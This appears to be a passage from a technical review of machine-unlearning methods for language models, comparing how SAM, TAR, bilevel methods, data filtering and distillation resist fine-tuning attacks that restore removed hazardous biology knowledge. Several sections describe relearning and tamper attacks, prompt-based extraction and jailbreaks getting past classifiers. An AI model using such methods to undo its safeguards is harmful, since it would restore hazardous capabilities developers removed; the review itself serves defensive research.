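With $\nabla f=(3,4)$ and $\rho=0.01$, $\delta^*$ is $(0.006,0.008)$, which raises the forget loss by about 0.05. The developer recalculates the forget gradient at $\theta+\delta^*$ and applies it to $\theta$, ignoring how $\delta^*$ depends on $\theta$. This is the same first-order approximation as before, but the simulated attack takes one extra gradient, whereas TAR's takes 64 training steps. The technique is called sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), and researchers originally used it to improve models' performance on new data.

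Substituting $\delta^*$ into the forget loss gives approximately $f(\theta)+\rho\lVert\nabla f(\theta)\rVert$. SAM therefore steers training towards weights where the forget loss is low and has a small gradient, so that small weight changes restore little of the knowledge.

Fan and colleagues go further and argue that training drives the curvature along the gradient towards zero, but this doesn't follow. If we ignore retention, a stationary point of the approximate objective satisfies $\nabla^2 f\,v=-\nabla f/\rho$, where $v$ is the gradient's direction. With $\rho=0.01$, $\nabla^2 f\,v$ is a hundred times the size of the gradient.

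They added SAM to NPO and attacked the unlearned Zephyr-7B model by fine-tuning it on a few examples from the forget set. For comparison, they tried changing the weights at random and averaging them over the course of training. The table shows their scores converted to accuracy on hazardous biology questions. The attacker made one pass through the examples in every column except the last.

| Method | MMLU | No attack | 20 examples | 40 examples | 60 examples | 20 examples, three passes |
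|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44 | 26 | 43 | 61 | 63 | 63 |
| NPO with SAM | 42 | 26 | 30 | 50 | 55 | 41 |
| NPO with random changes | 41 | 26 | 35 | 50 | 59 | 58 |
| NPO with weight averaging | 46 | 26 | 31 | 55 | 60 | 57 |

SAM helps against every attack, and its advantage is largest when the attacker makes several passes through a few examples. But 60 examples still restore accuracy to 55%, compared with about 64% for the original model. Random changes do as well as SAM when the attacker has 40 examples, and weight averaging almost matches it when the attacker has 20. Neither method involves an adversary, so much of the protection seems to come from smoothing in general.

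The simulated change is also tiny compared with real fine-tuning. If one training step changes each of 7 billion weights by 0.00001, the model moves by about 0.84, or 84 times the limit $\rho$. Fan and colleagues found that raising the limit to 0.1 interfered with unlearning. The worst-case guarantee therefore doesn't cover the attacks in their tests, although the training evidently has some effect beyond that limit.

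They have better evidence than most that the protection extends to attacks they didn't simulate. After fine-tuning on news articles, maths problems or film reviews, models unlearned using NPO with SAM recovered less of the removed knowledge than those unlearned using plain NPO. NPO with SAM also withstood prompts designed to bring out the hazardous knowledge, which made plain NPO much less effective. Both methods reduce general ability. MMLU accuracy is 42% with SAM and 44% without it, while Reisizadeh and colleagues measured 58% for the model before unlearning. RMU with SAM keeps accuracy at 57%, but resists relearning less well than NPO with SAM.

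### Attacks that differ slightly from the simulation

A defence trained against simulated attackers may work only against those attackers. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested this with the released TAR model for biology. Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks, each 1,000 steps long, using the original code and five random orderings of the data. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed and that the third raised accuracy to about 45%. In the new tests, the most successful run of each attack raised accuracy above 60%, close to the score of the undefended model.

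Qi and colleagues found a likely explanation in how TAR works. The first few steps of fine-tuning produce extremely large gradients, which seem to wreck the model before it can relearn anything. An attack that kept the early steps stable recovered most of the lost accuracy every time. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone also recovered most of it. That data should contain nothing the model was meant to forget, so they conclude that the knowledge was still in the model. These findings fit the version of TAR that answered 47% of the questions before the attacks and fewer afterwards.

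They also found more damage than the MMLU scores had shown. Accuracy fell from 74% to 5% on grade-school maths problems and from 55% to 21% on programming problems. The model often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?", and it complied with harmful requests more often than before. More generally, *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) describes defences against fine-tuning as typically poor at removing only their target.

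A defence's average score across attacks can hide the attacks that break it, and a real attacker would need only one that works. In the version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined, 20 of the 28 attacks were variations on fine-tuning with the same biology text. The two attacks that used LoRA largely broke the defence but made up only a fourteenth of the average.

Tamirisa and colleagues replied in a revised paper, confirming that results at 1,000 steps vary with the order of the data. They traced their earlier results to a software fault that had reused training orders in the tests. After correcting it, they found that resistance was consistent for 500 steps. The tables above show the revised results, averaged over three orderings.

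The reply supports a narrower claim. Resisting 500 steps is still an achievement for a model trained against 64-step attacks, and longer simulated attacks gave longer resistance. But Qi and colleagues describe the original claim as resistance for up to 5,000 steps, and the revised paper still reports weaker protection against LoRA.

Random variation is a wider problem in this field. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares a new defence with RepNoise, an older one that pushes harmful representations towards noise. After the same attack with three random seeds, RepNoise has harmfulness scores of 16, 44 and 37, where lower is better. The new defence scores between 25 and 27, so a comparison on the first seed alone would have wrongly favoured RepNoise.

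### Budgets and other kinds of attacker

*TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark of 21 models and nine attacks, cites an estimate that the best defences last several hundred steps when outside researchers test them. Their developers often claim thousands or tens of thousands. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that 10,000 steps on a relatively small model cost about $200. At that rate, 500 steps would cost about $10. The post also says that no rigorous study has measured how resistance changes with model size. This is a serious gap because MUDMAN's largest test model has 1 billion weights and TAR's has 8 billion.

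An attacker may not need to fine-tune. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, an ICML paper, points out that people who run a model themselves can alter its prompts or internal activations with far fewer resources. Tamirisa and colleagues designed TAR against fine-tuning alone and left prompt-based attacks to future work. A developer could simulate these other attacks too, but there is no natural point at which to stop adding possible attackers.

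*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) constructs a case in which a model contains no information about a dataset and still learns the task in a single step of fine-tuning. It concludes that a guarantee of tamper resistance has to limit what happens during the attack as well as what the model contains at release. This supports including the attacker in the optimisation problem, even though present methods simulate too few attackers to give such a guarantee.

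If the developer keeps control of the weights, resistance to relearning may be unnecessary. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* describes an unlearning method that fine-tuning can undo, but the developer can then reapply the unlearning update. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its own servers could reapply it after every job. Once the weights are public, the developer can't make an attacker apply the update.

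*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) is more pessimistic than TamperBench about open-weight models. It reports that attackers have consistently undone the leading methods within dozens of steps. It suggests running tamper-resistance training for much longer, or moving it into pretraining, before the model has finished learning what the developer wants it to forget.

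## The case against fine-tuning a finished model

All the methods so far adjust a finished model's weights until some loss is low. Some researchers think this usually hides knowledge without removing it. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls this behavioural suppression, meaning the model no longer gives the answer but someone may still be able to recover what it learned. If the critics are right, it matters little whether forgetting is on the lower level, on the upper level or in a weighted sum. A developer who wants the knowledge gone has to keep it out of the weights during pretraining, or move the model's useful behaviour into new weights.

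### Why a low loss doesn't settle what the weights contain

The forget and retain losses are averages over samples of text. They depend on the weights only through the model's output probabilities on those samples or, for RMU, its activations at one layer. Two models that match on these quantities have identical losses, even if their weights differ in what else they can do.

Very different weights can produce the same behaviour. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) cites an argument that a network with many more weights than it needs has many weight settings that give identical activations on every test sample. Some may contain nothing about the forget set, while others may hold the knowledge intact but disconnected from the output. A simple bilevel problem compares models only by $f$ and $r$, so models that tie on both losses still tie if we swap the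 levels. Training against a simulated attacker partly avoids this problem because it also tests weights that the attack can reach.

When several models have the same loss, the one a developer gets depends on where training starts. Fine-tuning starts from weights that contain the knowledge and stops when the loss is low, so it may leave the knowledge in the weights and only keep the model from using it.

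Suppose a model's output for some fact is the product $ab$, where $b$ stores the fact and $a$ connects it to the output. The original model has $a=1$ and $b=3$. An output of zero counts as forgetting, so fine-tuning minimises the forget loss $\tfrac12(ab)^2$. Each small gradient step lowers $a^2$ and $b^2$ by the same amount, so $b^2-a^2$ stays at 8. Training ends at $a=0$ and $b=\sqrt8\approx2.83$, where the forget loss is zero but $b$ keeps 94% of its original value.

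A model that never saw the fact might have both weights at a small starting value, say 0.1. If an attacker trains each model towards an output of 3 with a step size of 0.001, the unlearned model reaches 2.7 in about 260 steps, while the model that never saw the fact takes about 1,300.

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) similarly reports that supposedly erased knowledge was still detectable in the weights of trained networks. Fine-tuning tended to restore the knowledge's original encoding, even on unrelated data. The paper leaves larger, practical models to future work.

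### Fine-tuning towards the ideal outputs

The trouble may lie in the forget losses, which don't aim at the behaviour of a retrained model. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* by giving fine-tuning the ideal target. They trained a reference model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and an "oracle" of the same design on the English alone. Then they fine-tuned the reference model to copy the oracle's output probabilities in both languages until the two models' outputs were almost identical. They also trained a second model, starting from random weights, to copy the oracle.

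Next they fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps, at several learning rates. The student that began as the reference model relearned Korean much faster than the oracle learned it, while the student that began with random weights learned it at about the oracle's speed. The same pattern appeared when the skills to unlearn were multiplication and division and the skills to keep were addition and subtraction.

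Both students had the same target, so the difference probably comes from their starting weights. The oracle also shows how fast a model learns Korean from the attack data alone, a control that the relearning attack on BLUR lacked. But the models are small, and Korean made up half of the reference model's training data, a much larger share than a realistic forget set would be.

A theoretical result also counts against fine-tuning methods that use only gradients from the forget set. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that if a model was trained in stages, such methods can't match a retrained model without information about the original model's training history. Bilevel methods also use retain data, so this result doesn't rule them out. But according to the paper, the amount of retain data needed usually grows with the complexity of the data.

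None of this proves that fine-tuning can't remove knowledge. The losses allow removal as well as suppression, and some results look like removal. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) describes 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same fine-tuning attack. The attack never raised accuracy on WMDP above its level when damage to the retain set reached 0.1% during unlearning, so the accuracy lost before that point was not recovered.

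*Erase or Hide?* (2025) tested what information remains in the inner layers of unlearned models. After unlearning with an existing method, accuracy was about 0.2, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Accuracy so far below chance suggests that the layers still carry the information in a distorted form. The paper's own fine-tuning method brought accuracy to chance. These results therefore strongly support the critics' argument that a low loss does not prove removal, but give less support to broader claims about the limits of fine-tuning.

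### Filtering the data before pretraining

If a model never learns the material, an attacker has to teach it from scratch. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by pretraining models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats.

Their filter has two stages. The first searches for key terms that an LLM listed from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. Documents with at least two of these terms go to the second stage, a classifier that uses a small language model to decide which ones to drop. Over 90% of documents never reach the classifier, and filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

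For the main phase of pretraining, O'Brien and colleagues used the word list alone, which removed 8.4% of documents. They filtered the data for the shorter final phase in two ways and trained one model with each version. The list alone removed 9.4% of documents, and adding the classifier reduced this to 5.0%.

The attack fine-tuned models on the WMDP forget documents for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with existing post-training defences, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. One such defence, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. Before any attack, though, circuit breaking was the better defence on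 multiple-choice questions.

They acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a lot. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs. They hope that attackers will run short of good training data before computing power, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

### Finer filters and suppression during pretraining

Document filters miss fragments of forbidden material in otherwise harmless text. GPT-2, for example, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving knowledge of biology.

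Their largest model has 1.8 billion weights. Hiding the medical tokens during training left it no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole documents filtered out instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both comparisons were made before any attack. To catch up with the unfiltered model through fine-tuning, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens against token filtering as against RMU, but only 1.5 times as many against document filtering.

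In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) try to make labelling errors less harmful. They reserve a few attention heads and neurons for the forget domain, in this case biology. Text labelled as biology updates only these reserved weights, while some of the text labelled as harmless trains the rest of the network with the reserved weights switched off. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. In a small test model, forget text that had escaped labelling also mostly updated the reserved weights, so deleting them removed much of what the model had learned from that text. The method slows training by about 6%. It produces two models from one run, and the developer could give trusted users the one with the reserved weights intact.

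In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) add active forgetting to a document filter. They remove the most medical 20% of the training text and pretrain on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they take one gradient ascent step on the most medical quarter of the removed text. This resembles BLADE's alternation of repair and forgetting, but happens during pretraining. Gradient ascent gave the best trade-off of the seven forget losses they tried, although it tends to severely damage finished models.

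Two of these studies counted how many tokens of fine-tuning in the forbidden subject it takes to reach the unfiltered model's loss:

| Method | Biology, 254M weights (Shilov and colleagues) | Medicine, 1B weights (Glarou and Jaggi) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU after pretraining | 13 million | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering | 85–92 million | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | – | 0.23 million |
| Reserved weights, then deleted | 92 million | – |
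| Filtering with suppression | – | 2.09 million |

In the medicine test, RMU was added to document filtering and made the filtered model slightly harder to attack. Document filtering looks almost a thousand times more durable in the first column than in the second, but the two tests use different data and targets, and the second target may be easy for an attacker to reach. The attacker only had to predict medical papers as well as a model trained on general educational web pages does, and brief exposure to the papers' style might be enough. Glarou and Jaggi stress that even their best result is a small budget, equal to 0.01% of the model's pretraining tokens.

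### Distilling into new weights

Filtering the training data can't help a model that has already been trained, and it requires running a classifier over the whole corpus. Lee and colleagues instead propose suppressing the knowledge with ordinary unlearning, then training a new model from random weights to copy the suppressed model's outputs on unlabelled pretraining text. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and developers already use it to make cheaper models.

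The new model can copy only what appears in the suppressed model's outputs. In the two-weight example, the suppressed model still has $b=2.83$, but its output is zero. Training a new model with small initial weights to match this output does not push $b$ up.

Lee and colleagues suppressed knowledge in models using gradient difference, maximum entropy and RMU, then distilled the suppressed models. Each time, the distilled model relearned the knowledge more slowly than the suppressed one, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The suppression stage needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data.

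A student model inherits the faults of a poor teacher. In the arithmetic test, the RMU teacher kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, compared with 80% for the maximum-entropy teacher, and its student was less resistant than the maximum-entropy teacher's student. *DUET* (2026) reports that copying all the behaviour of a model unlearned by gradient ascent led to both weak forgetting and damaged general knowledge.

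Bilevel unlearning could still be useful as the first stage, since a teacher that better balances forgetting and retention should produce a better student. Lee and colleagues did not test a bilevel teacher.

Training a new model from random weights is expensive. Their cheaper version, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), only partly resets the old one:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N,$$

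where $N$ is a set of random weights, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to discard, and $\beta$ scales the noise. Distillation then repairs the damaged copy until it recovers 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or until it has seen the pretraining data once. With $\alpha=0.6$, every weight shrinks to 40% of its old value before the noise is added. In the two-weight example, this reduces $b$ from 2.83 to 1.13, and without noise distillation leaves it there because the output is already correct.

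A larger $\alpha$ slows relearning but lengthens the repair. On the language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest setting matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation. The results on WMDP are less impressive. UNDO made Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, more resistant to relearning but lowered its MMLU scores by 4.88% on average. Other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled too briefly, using 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining corpus.

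### Limits of filtering and retraining

These alternatives are poorly suited to a steady flow of deletion requests. Filters, reserved weights and suppression during pretraining all require the developer to choose the target before training, so someone who asks for deletion a year later would have to wait for the next model. UNDO can start from a finished model, but each use takes 60% of the compute of a training run. Handling one batch of requests a month would therefore take as much compute as training seven new models a year.

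Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had an LLM write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from doing so, but none of the defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. A search tool could supply such text automatically, although a user with access to the same tool could find it without the model.

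A model may also work out missing facts from related ones, which may partly explain why the retrained model could answer some questions about the MUSE News articles. Rathi and Radford add that some texts improve a forbidden capability without containing forbidden knowledge, so a classifier for that knowledge will miss them.

Filtering seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it gives little protection against toxic language or willingness to help with harmful requests, because neither depends on precise knowledge. Filtering can also make it harder to teach a model to refuse. When Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse medical questions, the model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The model trained with hidden tokens learned the distinction well, and refused medical questions twice as often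 as the unfiltered model.

### When users can't reach the weights

Defenders of unlearning can reply that a relearning attack requires access to the weights. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers, users see only the outputs, and reliable suppression may be all the company needs. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* argues that output control should be the goal. Like the critics, it starts from the fact that very different weights can produce identical behaviour, and it concludes that closeness to a retrained model's weights is a poor measure of success. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", accepts that suppression can be desirable but objects to calling it unlearning.

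This reply is reasonable for preventing misuse, as long as the suppression also withstands clever prompts. A company can add classifiers that check prompts and answers, but Rathi and Radford note that low-effort jailbreaks still get past them. A suppressed model may then output the information it was meant to withhold, while a model trained on properly filtered data has much less of it to output. The reply is weaker for privacy, because a person who asks for their data to be deleted may object to the company keeping it at all, even if no user can extract it.

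Public information about released models is mostly about filtering. O'Brien and colleagues cite statements from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and others about filtering harmful content out of pretraining data, but note that no developer gave precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. Rathi and Radford write that most leading developers use basic filtering for safety. The results for BLUR, OFMU and BLADE come from research experiments, so they don't show whether any developer has used bilevel unlearning in a released model.

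## Does the nesting explain the results?

Reisizadeh and colleagues put forgetting on the lower level and report, without giving numbers, that the opposite order worked badly on their datasets. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues put retention on the lower level and publish a test in which the opposite order worked badly. The two findings are compatible because each group swapped the levels of an algorithm designed for its own preferred order. The BLADE tests also help answer the more basic question of whether that method needs an inner loop at all.

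### BLADE with its parts removed

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues changed one part of BLADE at a time and trained each version once on MUSE Books. The combined score is higher when a model retains less memory of the novels and more of its other knowledge.

| Version | Knowledge of the novels | Verbatim memory | Retained knowledge | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full BLADE | 0.110 | 0.000 | 0.658 | 0.823 |
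| No inner loop | 0.072 | 0.000 | 0.631 | 0.819 |
| Entropy loss without the clamp | 0.161 | 0.003 | 0.604 | 0.780 |
| Levels swapped | 0.372 | 0.643 | 0.651 | 0.506 |
| All weights trained, no adapters | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.306 | 0.459 |
| No Lagrangian | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.092 | 0.233 |
| Gradient ascent as forget loss | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.160 |
| NPO as forget loss | 0.457 | 0.997 | 0.662 | 0.009 |
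| Logit margin as forget loss | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Removing the inner loop lowers the combined score by 0.004. In the main experiments, the full method's score on Books had a standard deviation of 0.01 across five seeds, so this difference could easily be noise. The version with the inner loop retains a little more and forgets a little less, so the loop may slightly shift the balance between the two. Without the loop, BLADE is a single-loop method with a retain budget, much like PDU with adapters and a different forget loss.

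The version without the Lagrangian still takes three repair steps before every forgetting step, yet it loses almost all its retained knowledge. So the inner loop can't protect the model by itself, and the retention terms in the outer step work nearly as well without it as with it. A separate sweep also suggests that the inner loop matters little. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues varied the inner learning rate by a factor of 200, from $10^{-5}$ to $2\times10^{-3}$, and report that the combined score changed by at most 0.07 on Books and 0.045 on the smallest TOFU task.

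These results don't show that the multiplier has to adapt, because turning off the Lagrangian sets the outer step's weight on retention to zero, which would harm most unlearning methods. The table lacks a version with no inner loop and a fixed weight of 1, which would be an ordinary weighted sum with BLADE's forget loss and adapters. If that version also scored about 0.82, neither the nesting nor the multiplier would explain BLADE's result on Books.

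Toufikuzzaman and colleagues conclude from the last three rows that only a bounded loss that switches itself off works in their framework. Gradient ascent fits that explanation, but the other two losses need different ones:

- *NPO* has a lower bound, and the model trained with it didn't collapse. It kept its retained knowledge and could still recite the novels almost perfectly, so the forgetting was too weak.
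- *The logit-margin loss* also has a lower bound, but it works on a much larger scale. If the top logit is 20 above the average, the loss is 400, while clamped entropy can't exceed 7.26 for this model. BLADE starts with a weight of 1 on retention. When the same researchers ran PDU on MUSE, they listed a value of 50 for what appears to be its starting weight.

Both losses might do better with their own settings. Entropy without the clamp scores 0.780, so most of the advantage over gradient ascent comes from using entropy, and the clamp adds about 0.04.

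On Books, then, the retention terms, the adapters and the choice of forget loss all matter far more than the inner loop.

The evidence for the inner loop is stronger on MUSE News, where the forget and retain sets are more alike. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues compared zero, three and six inner steps at eight settings of the retain budget. Three steps consistently beat none, and six brought no further gain. This is what they predicted for harder data.

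But three inner steps also mean three more batches of retain data per round. The benefit may come from this extra training, which a single-loop method could get from larger retain batches. If the benefit came from solving the lower-level problem more accurately, six steps should have helped more than three.

### What the swapped version tested

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues argued against inner forgetting because several unopposed forgetting steps would do damage that one outer step couldn't repair. Instead, the swapped model forgot too little, while its retained knowledge was within 0.01 of the full method's. Its verbatim memory was 0.64, compared with 0.15 for the retrained model.

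They attribute the failure to the multiplier, which kept growing until the outer step penalised forgetting too heavily. If so, the failure comes from combining inner forgetting with BLADE's multiplier rule, and capping the multiplier might prevent it.

Step sizes could also explain the results. BLADE's inner loop uses plain gradient descent and its outer loop uses Adam, which may move the model about 300 times as far per round. If each loop kept its own optimiser when the two goals were swapped, the model was trained to forget with the small steps and to retain with the large ones. The test would then have changed the strength of the two goals as well as their order.

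BLUR shows that a method can put forgetting first without failing in this way. When Toufikuzzaman and colleagues ran it on Books, it removed all verbatim memory and had a combined score of 0.74. BLUR takes one combined step at a time and has no inner forgetting loop, so the objection about unopposed forgetting steps doesn't apply.

The objection fits OFMU better, since Asif and Amiri take five or ten forgetting steps before each outer step. But OFMU's inner objective includes a term that discourages harm to retention, and its reported utility on TOFU does not show the predicted collapse. A direct comparison would help, but Asif and Amiri do not compare OFMU with BLUR or PDU on TOFU, and Toufikuzzaman and colleagues do not test OFMU.

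### The mirror image of BLUR

To swap the levels in BLUR, we exchange the two gradients in its update:

$$u'=\gamma\nabla r+\nabla f-\frac{\langle\nabla f,\nabla r\rangle}{\lVert\nabla r\rVert^2}\nabla r.$$

This direction lowers the retain loss at a fixed rate and adds the component of the forget gradient orthogonal to the retain gradient. It is the same as GU, the projection method of Zhou and colleagues, when GU protects a single average retain gradient.

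GU's results were mixed, but its success with CEU on TOFU suggests that putting retention first is not always a poor choice.

A fair swap also needs a new value of $\gamma$. Take the earlier example with $\nabla f=(1,0)$ and $\nabla r=(-2,1)$, and a small step of size $\eta$:

| Update | Change in forget loss | Change in retain loss |
|---|---|---|
| BLUR, $\gamma=1$ | $-\eta$ | $+\eta$ |
| Mirror image, $\gamma=1$ | $+1.8\eta$ | $-5\eta$ |
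| Mirror image, $\gamma=0.05$ | $-0.1\eta$ | $-0.25\eta$ |

The swapped order undoes forgetting at $\gamma=1$ but improves both losses at any $\gamma$ below 0.1. Reisizadeh and colleagues searched values of $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 2 on TOFU and between 0.8 and 1.2 on MUSE for their own order. If they tried similar values for the swapped order, it could have failed only because $\gamma$ was too large.

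### BLUR's own figures and the rerun

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues ran BLUR with the NPO loss on the same models that Reisizadeh and colleagues used. The rerun figures below are averages over five seeds, with standard deviations. All scores are out of 100 except TOFU utility, which both groups measured on the 1-billion-parameter model.

| Measure | Original | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU 5%, utility | 0.52 | 0.52 ± 0.02 |
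| TOFU 10%, utility | 0.55 | 0.09 ± 0.14 |
| News, retained knowledge | 46.7 | 27.4 ± 2 |
| News, knowledge of forget set | 29.0 | 30.2 ± 4 |
| News, verbatim memory | 0.0 | 14.6 ± 4 |
| Books, retained knowledge | 52.7 | 54.7 ± 2 |
| Books, knowledge of forget set | 0.0 | 17.5 ± 1 |

The rerun matches the original on the 5% TOFU task and slightly exceeds it on retained knowledge for Books. The large differences are on News and on the 10% TOFU task, where the standard deviation is larger than the average. The model there must have stayed usable with some seeds and become almost useless with others.

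Different metrics can't explain these two gaps, because the retrained model scores almost the same in both papers. Its retained News knowledge is 55.0 in one and 55.2 in the other, and its utility on the 10% TOFU task is 0.59 in both. The Books results are less comparable, because the retrained model's retained knowledge is 74.5 in one paper and 68.7 in the other.

The listed settings don't explain the gaps either, since both groups give the same learning rates, batch size, number of passes through the data and values of $\beta$ for these tests. But the rerun's settings table doesn't include $\gamma$, so the two groups may have used different values of $\gamma$.

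Selection may account for part of the difference. Reisizadeh and colleagues say they evaluated the models after unlearning and took the best as their final result, which favours lucky runs. But seeds alone are unlikely to explain the gap on News, because 46.7 is almost ten standard deviations above the rerun's average.

Implementations could also differ in how they apply BLUR's projection when they split a large batch into smaller ones. Projecting each part's gradient gives a different update from projecting the combined gradient. An ordinary weighted sum doesn't have this problem, because adding gradients in a different order gives the same total.

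The rerun also compares BLUR with plain NPO, which has the same forget loss but no projection. BLUR has a higher combined score on Books but a lower one on News and all six TOFU tasks. This is poor evidence that the projection helps, but the learning rates weren't equal. On TOFU, NPO used $3\times10^{-5}$ and BLUR used $10^{-5}$.

BLADE's lead over BLUR is weak evidence about the effect of the order of the levels, because the methods also differ in their forget loss, their trainable weights and how they protect retention. On Books, BLADE scores 0.46 if it trains all the weights, as BLUR does, and 0.01 if it uses BLUR's forget loss. Both scores are well below BLUR's 0.74.

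### How much the settings matter

PDU fared better than BLUR in the same rerun. On the 10% TOFU task, its utility is 0.59 with the 1B model and 0.68 with the 3B model, almost exactly what Entesari and colleagues reported. On News, it retains more than in the original paper. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues found that PDU needs tuning for each benchmark, so they used different settings on TOFU and MUSE.

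Other groups have run PDU. *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) includes it among eleven baselines, all with default settings, one seed and no checkpoint selection. Uniform defaults stop researchers from favouring their own method through tuning, but they disadvantage methods that depend on tuning. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) runs PDU on TOFU and MUSE. Neither comparison includes BLUR.

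Even NPO's learning rate varies from paper to paper. On TOFU, it is $10^{-5}$ for Reisizadeh and colleagues and in *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*, $3\times10^{-5}$ for Toufikuzzaman and colleagues, and $5\times10^{-5}$ in *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026). The starting model can also differ. For MUSE, *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* first fine-tunes the released models on questions and answers, because their original training used only raw text.

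The length of training is another hidden setting. With batches of 32, ten passes come to about 13 steps when the TOFU forget set has 40 questions, 63 when it has 200 and 125 when it has 400. The 1B model's utility in the rerun falls accordingly:

| Method | 40 questions | 200 questions | 400 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| BLUR–NPO | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
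| BLADE | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

With 40 questions to forget, BLUR removes little, and the model still assigns an average probability of 0.68 to the answers it should lose. With 400, the model loses most of its ability. BLADE stops when its forget loss levels off, while the other methods complete all ten passes. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* stops gradient ascent and another unbounded method after 1 to 2.5 passes, because ten would ruin the model. A similar stopping rule might have improved BLUR's score on the largest task without any change to its nested structure.

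### Time and memory

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues measured training time and peak memory on a single H100 graphics processor. Each cell gives minutes, then gigabytes.

| Test | GradDiff | NPO | BLUR–NPO | PDU | BLADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU 10%, 1B model | 2.2 / 23.6 | 5.9 / 29.2 | 6.0 / 36.5 | 2.0 / 20.9 | 12.8 / 12.2 |
| TOFU 10%, 3B model | 15.4 / 40.7 | 23.9 / 47.0 | 27.3 / 66.3 | 15.3 / 39.8 | 38.2 / 13.4 |
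| MUSE Books, 7B | 42.6 / 39.5 | 93.8 / 79.2 | 96.0 / 79.2 | 75.1 / 39.5 | 111.7 / 19.3 |
| MUSE News, 7B | 102.8 / 39.5 | 119.3 / 79.2 | 118.3 / 79.2 | 106.4 / 39.5 | 133.5 / 19.3 |

BLUR takes about as long as NPO in three of the four tests and 14% longer in the fourth, as expected of a method without an inner loop. On TOFU, it needs 7.3 GB more memory than NPO with the smaller model and 19.3 GB more with the larger one, about what three extra copies of the gradient would take up at two bytes per weight.

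The 7B memory figures are less reliable. Gradient ascent also takes 79.2 GB, twice as much as GradDiff, even though GradDiff does the same work and also processes retain data. The methods probably ran with different memory-saving settings.

BLADE is the slowest of the five methods in every test. It takes 13% longer than BLUR on News and more than six times as long as PDU on the smaller TOFU model. Its low memory use comes from the adapters, because training needs no gradients or optimiser state for the frozen weights. A weighted sum with adapters would save memory in the same way and wouldn't need the inner loop.

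Asif and Amiri say that OFMU's inner steps add a negligible amount to its running time because there are far fewer of them than outer steps. But their formula for OFMU's computation multiplies the two numbers. By that formula, OFMU with five inner steps does about six times the work of a single-loop method with the same number of outer steps.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

A fair test would give every version the same forget loss, adapters and optimiser, and change only the constraint and the inner loop. Clamped entropy is a good choice of loss because a model can reach its minimum on either level. Four versions would separate the effect of the inner loop from that of the order:

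| Outer problem | Without an inner loop | With an inner loop |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise the forget loss within a retain budget | as in PDU | three retain steps first, as in BLADE |
| Minimise the retain loss within a limit on the forget loss | as in SAUL | three forgetting steps first |

A tuned weighted sum would be the baseline, and BLUR and its mirror image would test the order for methods that use projection. The following conditions would keep the comparison fair:

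- *Equal computation.* A nested round with three inner steps uses five batches, four of them from the inner loop's side. The matching single-loop version should therefore use batches four times as large on that side.
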